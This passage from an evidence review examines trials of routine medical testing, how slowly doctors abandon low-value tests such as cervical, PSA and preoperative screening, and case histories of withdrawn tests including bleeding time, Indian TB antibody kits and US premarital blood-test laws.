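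In POST-PCI, about 92% of eligible patients in the routine testing group had a stress test at one year, compared with 9% or 10% in standard care. Crossover can't have hidden much of an effect, because adjusting for it increases the difference in the main outcome only from half a percentage point to about 0.6 points.

DIAD is the trial most open to the objection that treatment has since changed, because it ran from 2000 to 2007. Finding silent disease might be more useful if doctors can now treat it better. But better prevention for everyone with diabetes would leave fewer heart attacks for screening to avert, so newer treatment could just as well weaken the case for screening. POST-PCI is harder to dismiss as outdated, since 96% of its patients had modern stents that release a drug to keep the artery open. The cataract trial dates from the 1990s, but changes since then would favour testing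 only if the operation had become riskier or the tests more useful.

These trials also give little support to the argument that a routine test helps some patients even if the average patient gains nothing. In POST-PCI, among patients whose stenting had followed a heart attack or unstable angina, the main outcome occurred in 6.6% with routine testing and 8.5% with standard care. Among the other patients, the rates were 5.1% and 4.9%. But if testing had the same effect in both kinds of patient, a contrast at least this large would occur by chance about 45% of the time. The American College of Cardiology's *Pragmatic Trial Comparing Symptom-Oriented Versus Routine Stress Testing in High-Risk Patients* (2022) reports no sign of a special benefit for patients with diabetes either. Schein and colleagues found no benefit in any group when they divided patients by age, sex, race, physical condition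 or medical history.

The subgroup argument is strongest for glucose monitoring. Only 66 of the 450 patients had been diabetic for a year or less, so the trial provides little evidence about newly diagnosed patients, who have the most to learn from their readings. Young and colleagues also acknowledge that the trial was too small to show whether monitoring helps when a patient starts a new drug or changes dose.

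A related objection concerns the kind of monitoring. Parsons, Luzio and colleagues (2017), in *Self-monitoring of Blood Glucose in Non-Insulin Treated Type 2 Diabetes*, described plans for a trial of structured monitoring, which trains both patients and clinicians to interpret the readings. Earlier studies of such programmes had found that HbA1c fell by close to 0.5 points. Young and colleagues gave messages to patients and summaries to doctors, but many doctors overlooked the summaries. Their result is therefore a good guide to once-daily monitoring in ordinary practice, but a poor guide to programmes in which somebody reliably acts on the readings.

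None of these trials shows that a test is always useless. POST-PCI compared routine testing with testing for a clinical reason, so it does not justify refusing a stress test to a patient with new chest pain. AHRQ's summary makes a similar distinction for cataract patients, who should still have any test they would need if they were not having surgery.

### Later evidence

Two further trials of testing before cataract surgery agreed with the first. Sightsavers reports a total of 353 complications with routine testing and 354 with selective testing or none across the three trials. This is less independent confirmation than it appears, because the trial by Schein and colleagues included about nine-tenths of the operations. Testing continued despite these results, and the *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* cites a later study of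 440,857 patients in which more than half still had a preoperative test.

*Screening for asymptomatic coronary artery disease in patients with diabetes mellitus* notes that DIAD quickly influenced guidelines despite its limited power to detect a benefit. The DYNAMIT trial in France randomised 631 people with diabetes to screening or no screening. *Detection of silent myocardial ischemia in asymptomatic patients with diabetes* reports that the researchers stopped it early because recruitment was difficult and events were fewer than expected. Like DIAD, it therefore had limited power. *Screening for Coronary Artery Disease in Patients with Diabetes* counts five randomised trials of such screening, and the 2026 meta-analysis notes that trials have still not shown that routine screening improves major outcomes. The repeated lack of a demonstrated benefit somewhat strengthens the case against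 routine screening, though the trials differed in the treatment that followed an abnormal result.

Adamu, Mashilo and colleagues (2025), in *Routine stress testing with subsequent coronary angiography versus standard of care*, pooled six trials with 6,290 patients to study routine stress testing after stenting. They found more repeat procedures with routine testing but no clear reduction in deaths or heart attacks. The pooled figures deserve little weight because some of the trials evaluated routine angiograms instead of stress tests, and because they counted 38 deaths across all six trials when one of them, POST-PCI, had 51.

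The case against routine stress testing therefore still rests mainly on the POST-PCI trial. Adamu and colleagues report that American guidelines now recommend against it for patients without symptoms. The 2024 European guidelines acknowledge the new evidence but make no specific recommendation.

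## How fast testing falls after the evidence turns against it

LeLaurin, Pluta and colleagues (2025), in *Time to de-implementation of low-value cancer screening practices*, gathered studies of insurance claims and national surveys to work out how long American doctors took to give up six kinds of cancer screening. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues advice on preventive care, gives all six a grade D, meaning that the screening has no net benefit or does more harm than good. They measured the time from the main publication behind the advice until use had fallen by half. They call this the time to de-implementation, but it measures de-adoption because they counted any fall in use.

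Cervical screening of women under 21 took four years to halve, counting from a 2009 study that compared women who had cervical cancer with women who did not. The task force advised against the practice in 2012. In a national sample of visits to doctors' offices, the screening rate among women aged 18 to 20 fell from 8.3% in 2011 to 3.0% in 2013. Among women over 65, screening took 16 years to halve, counting from 2000, when the last of the studies behind the advice against screening them appeared. That advice came in 2003. The share of older women on Medicare who had the test fell from 19.0% in 2002 to 9.4% in 2016.

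LeLaurin and colleagues suggest that testing fell faster among younger women because their rate was low to begin with. That explains little, because the younger women's rate fell by more than two and a half points a year and the older women's by less than one. Two of the paper's other explanations are more convincing. The gynaecologists' professional body told its members in 2009 to wait until a woman turned 21 to start testing, three years before the task force did. Patients also probably object less to starting a test later than to losing one they have had for decades.

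Screening for prostate cancer with the PSA blood test has not halved since the task force advised against it for all men in 2012. Among men aged 70 to 74 in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the share tested fell from 37.0% in 2011 to 32.8% in 2015, then rose to 50.3% by 2019. Among men aged 75 and over, it fell from 24.3% to 21.3% and then rose to 34.8% over the same years.

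The task force opposed PSA testing in 1996, called the evidence insufficient in 2002, and opposed testing men of 75 and over in 2008 and all men in 2012. In 2018 it left the choice to men aged 55 to 69 and their doctors, but kept its advice against testing men of 70 and over. Other medical societies disagreed with that advice, and doctors who resumed testing younger men may have resumed testing older ones too.

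For ovarian, thyroid, testicular and pancreatic screening, LeLaurin and colleagues found no national figures from both before and after the advice, and for pancreatic screening there were no published rates at all. The task force has opposed ovarian screening since 1996, yet 28% of primary care doctors in a 2012 survey said they did it, and 58% of gynaecologists in a 2016 survey said they regularly recommended it. The surveys covered different specialties, so they don't show a rise, but the practice was clearly still common. The two completed times, four and 16 years, therefore both come from cervical screening, which health insurers' quality measures now track, and practices that nobody monitors may well last longer.

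### Other tests in Medicare

Testing before cataract surgery is a simpler case because a large trial had already found no benefit from it. *Preoperative medical testing in Medicare patients undergoing cataract surgery* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2015) examined claims for 440,857 patients who had the operation in 2011, 11 years after that trial was published. In the month before surgery, 53% had at least one test. Guidelines had advised against routine testing since 2002 (Clark, 2015), but they had not changed the rate, according to Eye News' *How much money is wasted on tests prior to cataract surgery*.

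Older people have blood tests for many reasons, so some of the 53% would have had one anyway. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues compared the month before surgery with the previous 11 months. Spending on tests was 42% above the monthly average, so about 30% of that month's spending on tests was extra. This extra spending came to $4.8 million, or about $11 per patient, and extra office visits added another $28 per patient. This suggests that the operation prompted testing, but that 53% overstates how many patients had tests because of it.

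The differences between doctors are harder to explain by patients' health. Thirty-six percent of the ophthalmologists ordered tests for more than three-quarters of their patients, and a patient's chance of being tested depended mainly on which ophthalmologist managed the preparation for surgery.

Heart testing in Medicare rose before it fell. *Trends in High- and Low-Value Cardiovascular Diagnostic Testing* (Kini, Viragh and colleagues, 2019) used a 5% sample of patients in traditional Medicare, which pays for each service. Heart tests of all kinds rose from 275 per 1,000 people a year in 2000 to 359 in 2008, then fell to 316 in 2016. Stress tests before low-risk operations, such as cataract or hernia surgery, were uncommon throughout, preceding 2.4% of these operations in 2000, 3.8% in 2008 and 2.5% in 2016.

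Among patients who had stenting or bypass surgery, the share who had a routine stress test within two years fell from 49.2% for those treated in 2003 to 30.8% for those treated in 2014. The POST-PCI trial, which found no benefit from such tests, appeared only in 2022, so this fall can't have been a response to it. Professional societies had issued advice against overuse, and Medicare had begun cutting its fees for heart tests in 2004. The study behind these figures had no comparison group, so it cannot separate these causes. Meanwhile, the share of heart attack patients who had a recommended test of how well the heart pumps rose from 85.7% to 89.5%.

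In *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending*, Mafi, Reid and colleagues (2021) tracked 32 low-value services in traditional Medicare from 2014 to 2018, after doctors' societies had launched the Choosing Wisely campaign against unnecessary care. The share of patients who received at least one of the services fell from 36.3% to 33.6%, a decline they call marginal.

But testing fell by more than the total. More than half of the services used in 2018 were prescriptions, such as opioids for back pain, and these had risen by 9%. Excluding prescriptions and a few invasive procedures, low-value tests and screenings fell from 354 to 280 per 1,000 people, or by 21% in four years. Laboratory tests before low-risk surgery accounted for almost two-thirds of that drop. Tests to diagnose a symptom, such as a brain scan for a simple faint, rose by about 7% from a low level. At the same yearly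 rate of decline, low-value testing as a whole would take about 12 years to halve.

The most recent spending estimates show how much is spent on low-value services, but not whether that spending is falling. In *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, Kim and Fendrick (2025) used claims from 2018 to 2020 to estimate that Medicare spent $3.6 billion a year on 47 such services and patients spent another $0.8 billion. Five screening services with a grade D accounted for $2.6 billion of the total, and screening for chronic lung disease and for bacteria in the urine were the most expensive. The estimate excludes the follow-up care that needless tests can lead to. An earlier study they cite estimated this at $6 for every dollar spent on low-value PSA screening.

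MedPAC's *A Data Book* (2026), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, uses a different list of 31 services and covers traditional Medicare only. It estimates 2023 spending on these services at between $2.0 billion and $5.9 billion, depending on how strictly low value is defined. Treatments such as spinal injections account for more than half of this, leaving between $0.9 billion and $2.7 billion for tests. By the strict definition, 23.5% of patients received at least one of the 31 services, compared with the quarter or more that Schwartz and colleagues found with 26 services in 2008–2009. The lists differ, but the comparison shows no sign of a large fall over 14 years.

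| Service | Study | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical screening, women aged 18–20 | LeLaurin and colleagues | 8.3% (2011) | 3.0% (2013) | Down 64% |
| Cervical screening, women over 65 | LeLaurin and colleagues | 19.0% (2002) | 9.4% (2016) | Down 51% |
| PSA screening, men aged 70–74 | LeLaurin and colleagues | 37.0% (2011) | 50.3% (2019) | Up 36%, after a dip to 32.8% in 2015 |
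| Any test in the month before cataract surgery | Chen and colleagues | – | 53% (2011) | – |
| Stress test before low-risk surgery | Kini and colleagues | 2.4% (2000) | 2.5% (2016) | Up 4%, after a peak of 3.8% in 2008 |
| Stress test within two years of stenting or bypass | Kini and colleagues | 47.4% (2000) | 30.8% (2014) | Down 35% |
| Laboratory tests before low-risk surgery | Mafi and colleagues | 214 per 1,000 people (2014) | 166 per 1,000 people (2018) | Down 22% |
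| Any of 32 low-value services | Mafi and colleagues | 36.3% (2014) | 33.6% (2018) | Down 7% |
| Spending on 47 low-value services | Kim and Fendrick | – | $4.4 billion a year (2018–2020) | – |

### What claims data miss

An insurance claim lists a test, a date and a diagnosis code, but not the doctor's reason for ordering the test. Researchers have to infer the reason from the patient's other care around that time. Kini and colleagues treated a stress test in the 60 days before a low-risk operation as routine unless it fell close to an emergency visit or a hospital stay. *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery*, a study of the US health system for military veterans, counted a test only if it also followed a visit to a clinic that usually orders tests before surgery.

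The definition of a low-value test can affect the measured rate more than any change over time. MedPAC counts 0.3 low-value stress tests for stable heart disease per 100 patients under its strict definition, at a cost of $92 million, and 3.0 under its broad definition, at a cost of $834 million. Radiology Business explains that the broad definition catches more inappropriate care but also wrongly labels some justified care as low-value. Kini and colleagues could class less than 9% of all heart tests in any year as either high or low value.

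Some rules for classifying tests as low-value also depend on what happened after the test. Kini and colleagues did not count a stress test after stenting as low-value if the patient had another procedure on the heart arteries within 30 days, because they assumed the test had found something important. Yet the extra procedures in the POST-PCI trial did not clearly help patients, so the rule excludes some of the tests that did the least good from the low-value count. When Kini and colleagues dropped the rule, the trend stayed much the same, so it affects the measured level of low-value testing more than the decline.

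An imperfect rule for counting low-value tests can still show a trend if its errors stay constant, but a change in diagnosis coding alters those errors. Medicare moved to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, halfway through the period that Mafi and colleagues studied. More than four-fifths of the drop in laboratory tests before surgery had occurred by 2016, and yearly heart screening of people without symptoms fell by more than a third between 2015 and 2016, then partly recovered. Some of this may reflect the new codes rather than a change in care. Mafi and colleagues repeated their analysis on services that depend little on diagnosis codes, but laboratory tests before surgery do depend on them, because the tests counted as low-value only in patients whose codes showed no serious illness. Kim and Fendrick also warn of deliberate recoding. If Medicare stopped paying for head scans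 after a faint, doctors might record a fall instead.

Missing medical history has a similar effect. The study of cervical screening in women over 65 did not identify those who had had a hysterectomy, an abnormal result or too few earlier tests. Screening was appropriate for some of these women, so use should never fall to zero, and halving it may remove more than half of the needless tests. Surveys avoid the coding problem but depend on people remembering what they did and being willing to admit it. Surveys gave consistently higher rates of PSA screening than claims did.

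### How the start date and the threshold change the answer

There is no rule for deciding when the evidence has turned against a test. The ASCO Post's *Low-Value Cancer Screenings May Continue for Years Following Guideline Change* reports the times for cervical screening as one year and 13 years, counting from the task force's advice. Counting from the earliest study supporting that advice in each case gives 12 and 21 years.

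| Clock starts at | Women under 21 | Women over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest supporting study | 12 years | 21 years |
| Main or latest study | 4 years | 16 years |
| Task force advice | 1 year | 13 years |

Doctors gave up screening older women either 13 times as slowly as screening younger women or less than twice as slowly, depending on the start date. Counting from the earliest date probably overstates the delay, since a single early study seldom justifies a change in practice. Counting from the date of the advice understates it if the task force was slow to act. The choice of start date matters much less for a test with one decisive trial, such as testing before cataract surgery.

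The 50% threshold is also a convention. Stress testing after stenting or bypass surgery fell by 37% from its peak in 11 years, so it would meet a threshold of 33% but not one of 50%. The 50% threshold groups a practice that fell by 40% with one that rose by 36%, as PSA screening did. Measurement stops once use has halved, so a later rebound would not affect the figure.

Coenen, de Wind and colleagues (2022), in *The slow de-implementation of non-evidence-based treatments*, used a much higher threshold. They followed five treatments for back pain in Dutch hospitals from 1991 to 2018 and measured how long each took to fall by 84%, a figure taken from a theory that the last 16% of clinicians to change are laggards. Three treatments reached it, after 17 to 19 years. Hospital bed rest for a slipped disc fell by 81%, just short of the threshold. But average use of bed rest for ordinary back pain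 was already 53% lower in the period ending five years after the guideline than before the first evidence against it, so under the 50% threshold it would have counted as abandoned many years sooner.

How far a practice falls also depends on how common it was before the trial. *Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* found that blood sugar control in intensive care units there changed little after a large trial of very tight control. Guidelines had recommended tight control, but these units had never adopted it, so they had almost nothing to abandon. A small fall after a trial can therefore mean that doctors resisted the evidence or that they were sceptical of the practice from the start.

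### Whether practices are dropped more slowly than they are adopted

Howard, Kenline and colleagues (2010), in *Is comparative effectiveness research effective?*, give reasons to expect that doctors drop old practices more slowly than they adopt new ones. Fee-for-service payment, marketing, faith in technical progress and the malpractice system all encourage doctors to adopt new treatments, and may also discourage them from giving up existing ones. These reasons do not establish that the difference exists, and the usual comparison between adoption and abandonment is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

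*Revisiting time to translation* (Khan, Chambers and Neta, 2021) gives the adoption figure closest to the screening results. For five practices in cancer prevention and screening, the time from a landmark study to 50% use averaged 15 years, ranging from 13 for doctors' advice to quit smoking to 21 for mammography. The decline of cervical screening in older women, at 16 years, is close to that average. Screening in women under 21 fell much faster, and PSA screening fell more slowly or not at all.

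The average adoption time is probably too low because it includes only practices that reached 50% uptake. Khan and colleagues measured how long five practices took to reach that level, but left out lung cancer screening, whose guideline was recent and whose uptake was below 5%. Dropping PSA screening from the abandonment average in the same way would leave just two cases, with an average of 10 years.

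The thresholds also differ, because adoption means going from almost no use to use by half of all eligible people, while de-adoption in LeLaurin's study means halving whatever use there was. All three screening practices with data were already below 50% when the task force advised against them, so a fall of four to 19 percentage points would have counted as de-adoption, compared with the rise of about 50 needed for adoption. By that standard, abandoning the tests should have been easier, which makes the slow cases look worse.

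Many researchers also quote an average of 17 years for evidence to reach practice. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, traced this figure to an article from 2000 whose own analysis gave 15.6 years to reach 50% use, with large differences between fields. Coenen and colleagues compared their Dutch results with the 17-year figure and suggested that removing an entrenched treatment may be harder than introducing a new one. But they required an 84% fall, while the adoption research required only a 50% rise, so their comparison was biased towards finding that abandonment is slower.

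Some treatments have also disappeared quickly. In the 1990s many women with breast cancer had very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own blood stem cells. In 1999 three randomised trials showed that this was no better than ordinary chemotherapy. Howard, Kenline and colleagues (2011) counted 3,108 of these procedures in 1998, 1,363 in the year after the results and only 76 in 2002, although use had begun to fall before the results came out.

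The treatment had severe side effects, so patients had good reason to refuse it once the evidence showed no survival benefit. Howard and colleagues' 2010 paper found that most hospitals performed fewer procedures because patients and referring doctors lost interest, not because the hospitals decided to stop. Insurers probably mattered little, since hospitals gave up the procedure about as fast in states that required insurers to cover it as in other states.

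The same paper calls this case an outlier, but use of other treatments it describes also fell faster than the adoption average would suggest. Use of a breathing therapy for chronic lung disease fell by about half within three years of a negative trial. Prescriptions of calcium channel blockers after a heart attack fell by three-quarters over three years, after studies linked them to harm. Use of hormone therapy after the menopause was down 38% two years after the second of two trials. But evidence of harm doesn't guarantee a quick response. Use of the blood pressure drug doxazosin fell by only 22% in three years, even though a trial had found substantially more heart problems with it. *Impact of Trials on Clinical Practice* reports that doctors at one London hospital stopped giving a drug for septic shock altogether after a negative trial, but the manufacturer had withdrawn it at the same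 time.

These cases are not a fair sample, since researchers tend to study dramatic changes, but they are enough to reject a general rule that doctors abandon practices more slowly than they adopt them. The evidence better supports a narrower claim that use of routine tests tends to fall slowly when patients are used to them and the tests cause no obvious harm, as with cervical screening in older women and testing before cataract surgery. Among the tests, the clearest exception to slow decline is cervical screening in women under 21, most of whom had never had the test. Use of a familiar test can also fall quickly, as vitamin D testing did in Ontario, but the cause there was the public insurer's decision to stop paying for most of the tests, not a trial.

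## Case histories of tests that were withdrawn

Doctors may take decades to give up a test on their own, but an institution with enough authority can end it outright. A laboratory can stop performing it, a government can ban it, or a legislature can repeal the law that requires it.

### The bleeding time

A technician measures bleeding time by making a small cut in the patient's skin and timing how long it bleeds. The French physician Milian described the test in 1901. In 1910 Duke reported that cuts in the ear lobe bled longer in patients with few platelets, the blood cells that start a clot. In later versions, technicians cut the forearm instead, using a cuff to keep the pressure in the veins constant and a template to standardise the cut. Doctors used the test to diagnose platelet disorders and to predict which patients would bleed heavily during surgery.

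Rodgers and Levin (1990), in *A Critical Reappraisal of the Bleeding Time*, reassessed how well the test worked after locating 862 documents that discussed it. A 1989 review had found no evidence for using the test to screen patients before surgery, but recommended it in eight other situations, including liver disease and aspirin use. Rodgers and Levin objected that the review did not explain how to perform the test or interpret the result in any of these situations, and that the studies it cited did not support those uses. In a 1998 position article, two American pathologists' societies concluded that the test had no clinical benefit before surgery, according to *Bleeding Time*, guidance from the laboratory medicine association ADLM. The 2023 review *Bleeding time* gives the test's sensitivity for bleeding disorders as about 30%. Only 5% of patients with an abnormal result before surgery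 went on to bleed abnormally.

Each hospital laboratory could stop offering the test without waiting for a regulator to act. Lucia More, who ran a US Air Force laboratory, was trying to bring the Air Force up to date. She compiled a list of hospitals that had stopped offering it, including Massachusetts General and Vanderbilt, and sent it to Fritsma Factor, a website about blood clotting. The standards body for clinical laboratories later dropped its own document on the test. In a 2016 comment on Fritsma Factor, the laboratory specialist Donna Castellone wrote that "if this test was introduced today, we could never validate it".

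Lehman, Blaylock and colleagues (2001), in *Discontinuation of the Bleeding Time Test without Detectable Adverse Clinical Impact*, compared the five months before the test was withdrawn with the five months after to see whether patients came to harm. Doctors did not switch to platelet-aggregation testing, a more complex laboratory test, which they ordered nine times in each period. Platelet transfusions did not increase, and doses of desmopressin, a drug that reduces bleeding, fell from 24 to 10. Bleeding complications after major surgery did not rise significantly, though five months is too short to detect a small increase in bleeding, only a large one.

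Doctors could already judge the risk of bleeding better by asking patients whether they had bled heavily before. According to the 2023 review, a careful history and examination are more accurate than any laboratory test for this purpose. Many laboratories adopted the PFA-100, a machine that times how long a blood sample takes to plug a tiny hole. It spares the patient a cut, but its sensitivity for bleeding disorders is also about 30%. Some laboratories still perform the old test because doctors ask for it.

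### Blood tests for tuberculosis antibodies

Laboratories in poorer countries mostly diagnose tuberculosis by looking for the bacteria in sputum under a microscope. *Commercial Serological Antibody Detection Tests for the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, a systematic review from 2007, reports that this method misses many cases, with a sensitivity between 20% and 80% depending on the laboratory. Companies sold dozens of kits that tested blood for antibodies instead, some of which needed no laboratory equipment. The 68 studies of these kits in the review gave little support for using them.

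A later field study in India, *Poor Performance of Serological Tests in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Tuberculosis*, found that a positive result from the most commonly used kit was correct 50.4% of the time and a negative result 70.0% of the time. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a positive result is in people with the disease than in people without it, was between 1 and 1.8 for various combinations of kits. At a ratio of 1, a positive result does not change a patient's estimated chance of disease, and at 1.8 it would raise a 20% chance to only 31%.

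In 2011 the World Health Organization issued a strong recommendation against antibody test kits for active tuberculosis (TB). *Serological tests for the diagnosis of active tuberculosis* describes a model of replacing microscopy with antibody tests in India. In the model, costs to the TB control sector rise about fourfold, more people receive a false diagnosis, and the programme prevents less illness and early death.

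WHO's advice had no legal force, and commercial kits were still in use in China when *Diagnostic performance and problem analysis of commercial tuberculosis antibody detection kits* evaluated them in 2018. India, however, banned the manufacture, sale, distribution, use and import of the kits on 7 June 2012, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question. The health ministry's stated reason was that the kits gave "inconsistent and imprecise results, leading to wrong diagnosis" (quoted in Stop TB Partnership, 2012). The news site TB Online reports a government estimate that about 1.5 million people a year had been having the tests, at a total cost of $15 million.

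The ban did not end the testing. A later article on TB Online reported that imports had stopped but that Indian manufacturers were still making kits through loopholes in state regulation and private doctors were still recommending them. Its author also described being asked to speak against the ban at a symposium whose organiser claimed to have discovered a new Indian kit. A laboratory director quoted in BioSpectrum Asia's *Trends in the Indian TB diagnostic market* said that responsible companies had stopped using the kits but that others still imported them illegally. The size of the remaining market is uncertain because these are remarks by people in the field, not counts, and they conflict about imports.

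Good substitutes existed but were hard to get. *Initiative for Promoting Affordable and Quality Tuberculosis Tests (IPAQT)*, about a scheme to make the recommended tests cheaper, attributes their slow uptake to high prices, import duties, distributors' and laboratories' profits, and incentives for doctors. *Newer rapid TB diagnostic tests* (Kelamane, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2015) reports that in 2011 and 2012 India's private sector, which handled most suspected cases, had fewer than ten machines for Xpert, a rapid molecular test.

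Another unsuitable blood test partly replaced the banned kits. BioSpectrum India describes a letter from campaigners who complained that private laboratories were using interferon-gamma release assays (IGRAs) instead, which measure the immune system's response to TB bacteria. *Costs and Consequences of Using Interferon-γ Release Assays* explains that IGRAs cannot tell active disease from latent infection, which causes no illness and affects 40% or more of people in places where TB is common. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have active TB and that 40% of the other 800 have a latent infection. Even if the test detects every infection, it will be positive for 520 people, and only 38% of them will have active TB.

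### Blood tests for marriage licences

Many US states once required couples to have a syphilis test before marrying. Shafer (1954), in *Premarital Health Examination Legislation*, explains that the aim was to protect spouses and future children by postponing marriage until the infected partner had been treated or could no longer pass on the disease. Connecticut set the pattern in 1935 by requiring both partners to have a blood test and physical examination. By 1954, 40 states had similar laws.

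The tests found infections at first. Of 631,206 tests in 13 states between 1936 and 1941, 8,605 (1.4%) were positive, and most of the infected people officials interviewed had not known they were infected. But a positive test did not always lead to treatment. In New Jersey, doctors reported on 206 people about three months after a positive result. Of these, 113 were still in treatment, 34 were not, and 59 had disappeared.

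People who feared a positive result could also avoid the test. Some sent a friend in their place, and others married in a state without such a law. Illinois passed its law in 1937, and marriage licences in Cook County, which includes Chicago, fell by 19.8% between 1936 and 1939. Health officials accepted that some couples were evading the laws but denied that the laws were the main reason for falling marriage rates. *Wassermann Before Wedding Bells* (2019) judges the laws a failure as public health policy, citing the evasion, the difficulty of interpreting the blood tests, and doctors' disagreement about when syphilis was communicable.

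Far fewer tests were positive in later years. Mental Floss's *Why Did States Require Blood Tests for Marriage Licenses?* repeats an estimate that the country spent about $80 million on premarital syphilis tests and found 456 cases, or about $175,000 per case. The estimate is second-hand, but even if the cost per case is several times too high, this was an expensive way to find a treatable infection.

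Prenatal syphilis testing was better suited to protecting children. New York also required it in 1938, the year of its premarital law. The historian Allan Brandt, cited in HCB News, considers prenatal testing more successful. In California, which had a similar programme, infant deaths from syphilis fell from 6.50 to 0.15 per 1,000 between 1938 and 1945, though testing may not account for the whole fall.

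Only state legislatures could end the premarital tests, and they did so one at a time. New York repealed its law in 1985, after 47 years. Georgia dropped its syphilis requirement in 2003 (Fuller, 2003, *DOMESTIC RELATIONS Marriage Generally*).

Connecticut still required a premarital blood test more than 60 years after its original law, according to *Mandatory Premarital HIV Testing* (Ranelli, 2003), a report for the state's legislature. Montana was the last state to abandon premarital blood tests, ending its rubella test requirement in 2019.

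Illinois ended its premarital HIV test much sooner. From January 1988 both partners had to take the test at their own expense within 30 days before applying for a marriage licence. A positive result did not prevent the marriage. Officials expected to find 80 to 400 infections a year among 200,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Couples Rush to Wed, Avoid Test for AIDS*. In the first six months the tests found eight infections among 70,846 people. Ranelli cites a study that put the cost at $2.5 million, or $312,000 per infection found, compared with $2,000 in the state's counselling and testing programme.

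Figures from the first six months somewhat understated the yield. *For Better or for Worse?* (1990), a law journal note, gives a later total of 52 infections among 250,000 people. At the same cost per test, that is about $170,000 per infection found, still 85 times the cost in the state programme.

Many couples went elsewhere to marry. Licence applications in Cook County fell from 44,755 in 1987 to 35,158 in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Test Rule Brings 14% Drop in Illinois Marriages* reports that the researcher McKillip blamed fear of AIDS rather than the price of the test, because travelling to Wisconsin for a licence also cost money. But McKillip put the cost of a test and licence at $35 to $75 in Illinois, compared with $60 plus travel in Wisconsin, so price may have mattered to some couples.

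Within four months, AIDS specialists called for repeal, and one repeal bill failed in committee by a single vote. The legislature voted for repeal in June 1989, and the governor signed the bill that September, 21 months after testing began. Couples then received a brochure instead of a test. Louisiana had already repealed a similar law after six months. Texas had passed a law that would take effect only if HIV reached 0.83% of the population, which never happened.

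### Stool blood tests for hospital inpatients

The faecal occult blood test detects invisible traces of blood in stool. It is useful for bowel cancer screening in people without symptoms, but hospital doctors also began using it for patients with anaemia or dark stools. *Eliminating In-Hospital Fecal Occult Blood Testing* (Gupta, Tang and Agrawal, 2018) describes how Parkland Hospital in Dallas stopped this use.

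Parkland performed 31,790 fecal occult blood tests on inpatients and emergency patients from 2011 to 2014. The researchers reviewed the records of 400 patients with positive results and found that neither evidence nor guidelines supported the test in any of them. A third had dark stools, 24% had anaemia and 12% were visibly bleeding. Only two had the test for cancer screening. The sample did not include patients with negative results, who made up 83% of the total, but *Use and abuse of fecal occult blood tests* found that none of 729 inpatients at a community hospital had the test for cancer screening.

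The test failed the decision-value rule because the right next step was usually the same whatever the result. A patient with visible bleeding is already known to be bleeding. A patient with unexplained iron-deficiency anaemia needs a camera examination of the gut even if the stool test is negative, since bleeding can come and go. The tests cost about $5 each and only $40,000 a year for the hospital, so Gupta and colleagues argued mainly that they harmed patients. They collected cases in which a false negative had delayed a colonoscopy or a false positive had led to an unnecessary one.

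In early 2015 the hospital began a campaign of emails, announcements and lectures, and orders fell by 16%. The researchers then proposed removing the test altogether. They first won over their fellow gastroenterologists, some of whom were sceptical. Other departments agreed readily, partly because some of their doctors had been ordering the test only in the belief that gastroenterologists wanted it. After six months of discussion, a committee of senior doctors agreed to abolish the test. In November 2016 the hospital deleted it from the electronic ordering system, and use immediately fell by 98%.

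A few departments still bought their own kits, and the 98% figure may miss some of those tests because it comes from orders. Gupta and colleagues did not report how patients fared afterwards, so their study shows that removal stopped the testing but not that it was safe. In *Eliminating Inpatient Stool Guaiac Testing*, Ancha and Wang name three other institutions that have removed the test. A 2025 survey, *Comparison of Emergency Physicians' and Hospitalists' Attitudes Toward Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, found that emergency departments still use it widely. Hospitalists asked for it more often than emergency physicians, but said it seldom changed what they did.

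### Who controlled the supply

Most published accounts of withdrawn tests describe successes, because a hospital that removes a test and restores it after complaints has little reason to write about it. These cases can therefore suggest what makes withdrawal possible, but not how often attempts succeed.

| Test | Who ended it | Time taken | What replaced it | Harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
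| Bleeding time | Hospital laboratories | Up to 11 years from the 1990 review in the hospital Lehman and colleagues studied; some laboratories continue | Bleeding history and other platelet tests | None detected in five months |
| TB antibody tests | India's health ministry | 5 years from the 2007 review, 1 year from WHO's advice | Better tests, scarce at first, and IGRAs | Unknown |
| Premarital syphilis test | State legislatures | 47 years from enactment to repeal in New York | Testing in pregnancy, already in place | Unknown |
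| Premarital HIV test | Illinois legislature | 21 months from the start of testing | A brochure | Unknown |
| Inpatient stool blood test | A hospital committee | 15 years from a critical audit in 2001, under 2 years from the hospital's own campaign | No new test | Not reported |

Testing stopped most completely where one organisation both made the decision and supplied the test. Parkland's doctors could ignore an email about stool tests, but they could not easily order a test that was no longer on the screen. India's ministry had more legal power than any hospital, but it had to enforce its ban on many private manufacturers, laboratories and doctors who could still profit from the kits. An insurer that stops paying for a test has less control, since patients can still buy it themselves.

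A law that requires couples to have a test before they marry can keep the test in use after doctors have lost faith in it. Illinois probably acted quickly because it counted every infection, had a much cheaper programme for comparison and could see couples leaving to marry elsewhere. The syphilis laws had once found many more cases, and their yield declined over decades, so no single result forced legislators to reconsider. Couples also had fewer places to go to avoid these laws when most states had them.

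### Whether a withdrawn test needs a substitute

Parkland did not need a new stool test, because doctors could go straight to the examination the patient needed anyway. Surgeons did not need to replace the bleeding time before surgery either, because they could ask patients about past bleeding. The number of platelet-aggregation tests in Lehman's study stayed steady, which suggests that surgeons didn't think they needed another laboratory test.

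TB was different because doctors still had to decide whom to treat after the bad test was banned, and the better tests were expensive and scarce. Some doctors turned to IGRAs, which could mislead them in much the same way. A substitute therefore matters most when doctors must still make the decision and have no other good way to do so. It also has to be affordable and available when the old test is withdrawn.

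New York tested pregnant women for syphilis throughout the 47 years of its premarital testing law, but having this substitute did not make the state withdraw the premarital test sooner. Prenatal testing was only a partial substitute because it could not protect a spouse. Legislators also did not have to choose between the tests, because couples paid for one and the law allowed both.

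## What clinicians say about why they keep ordering tests

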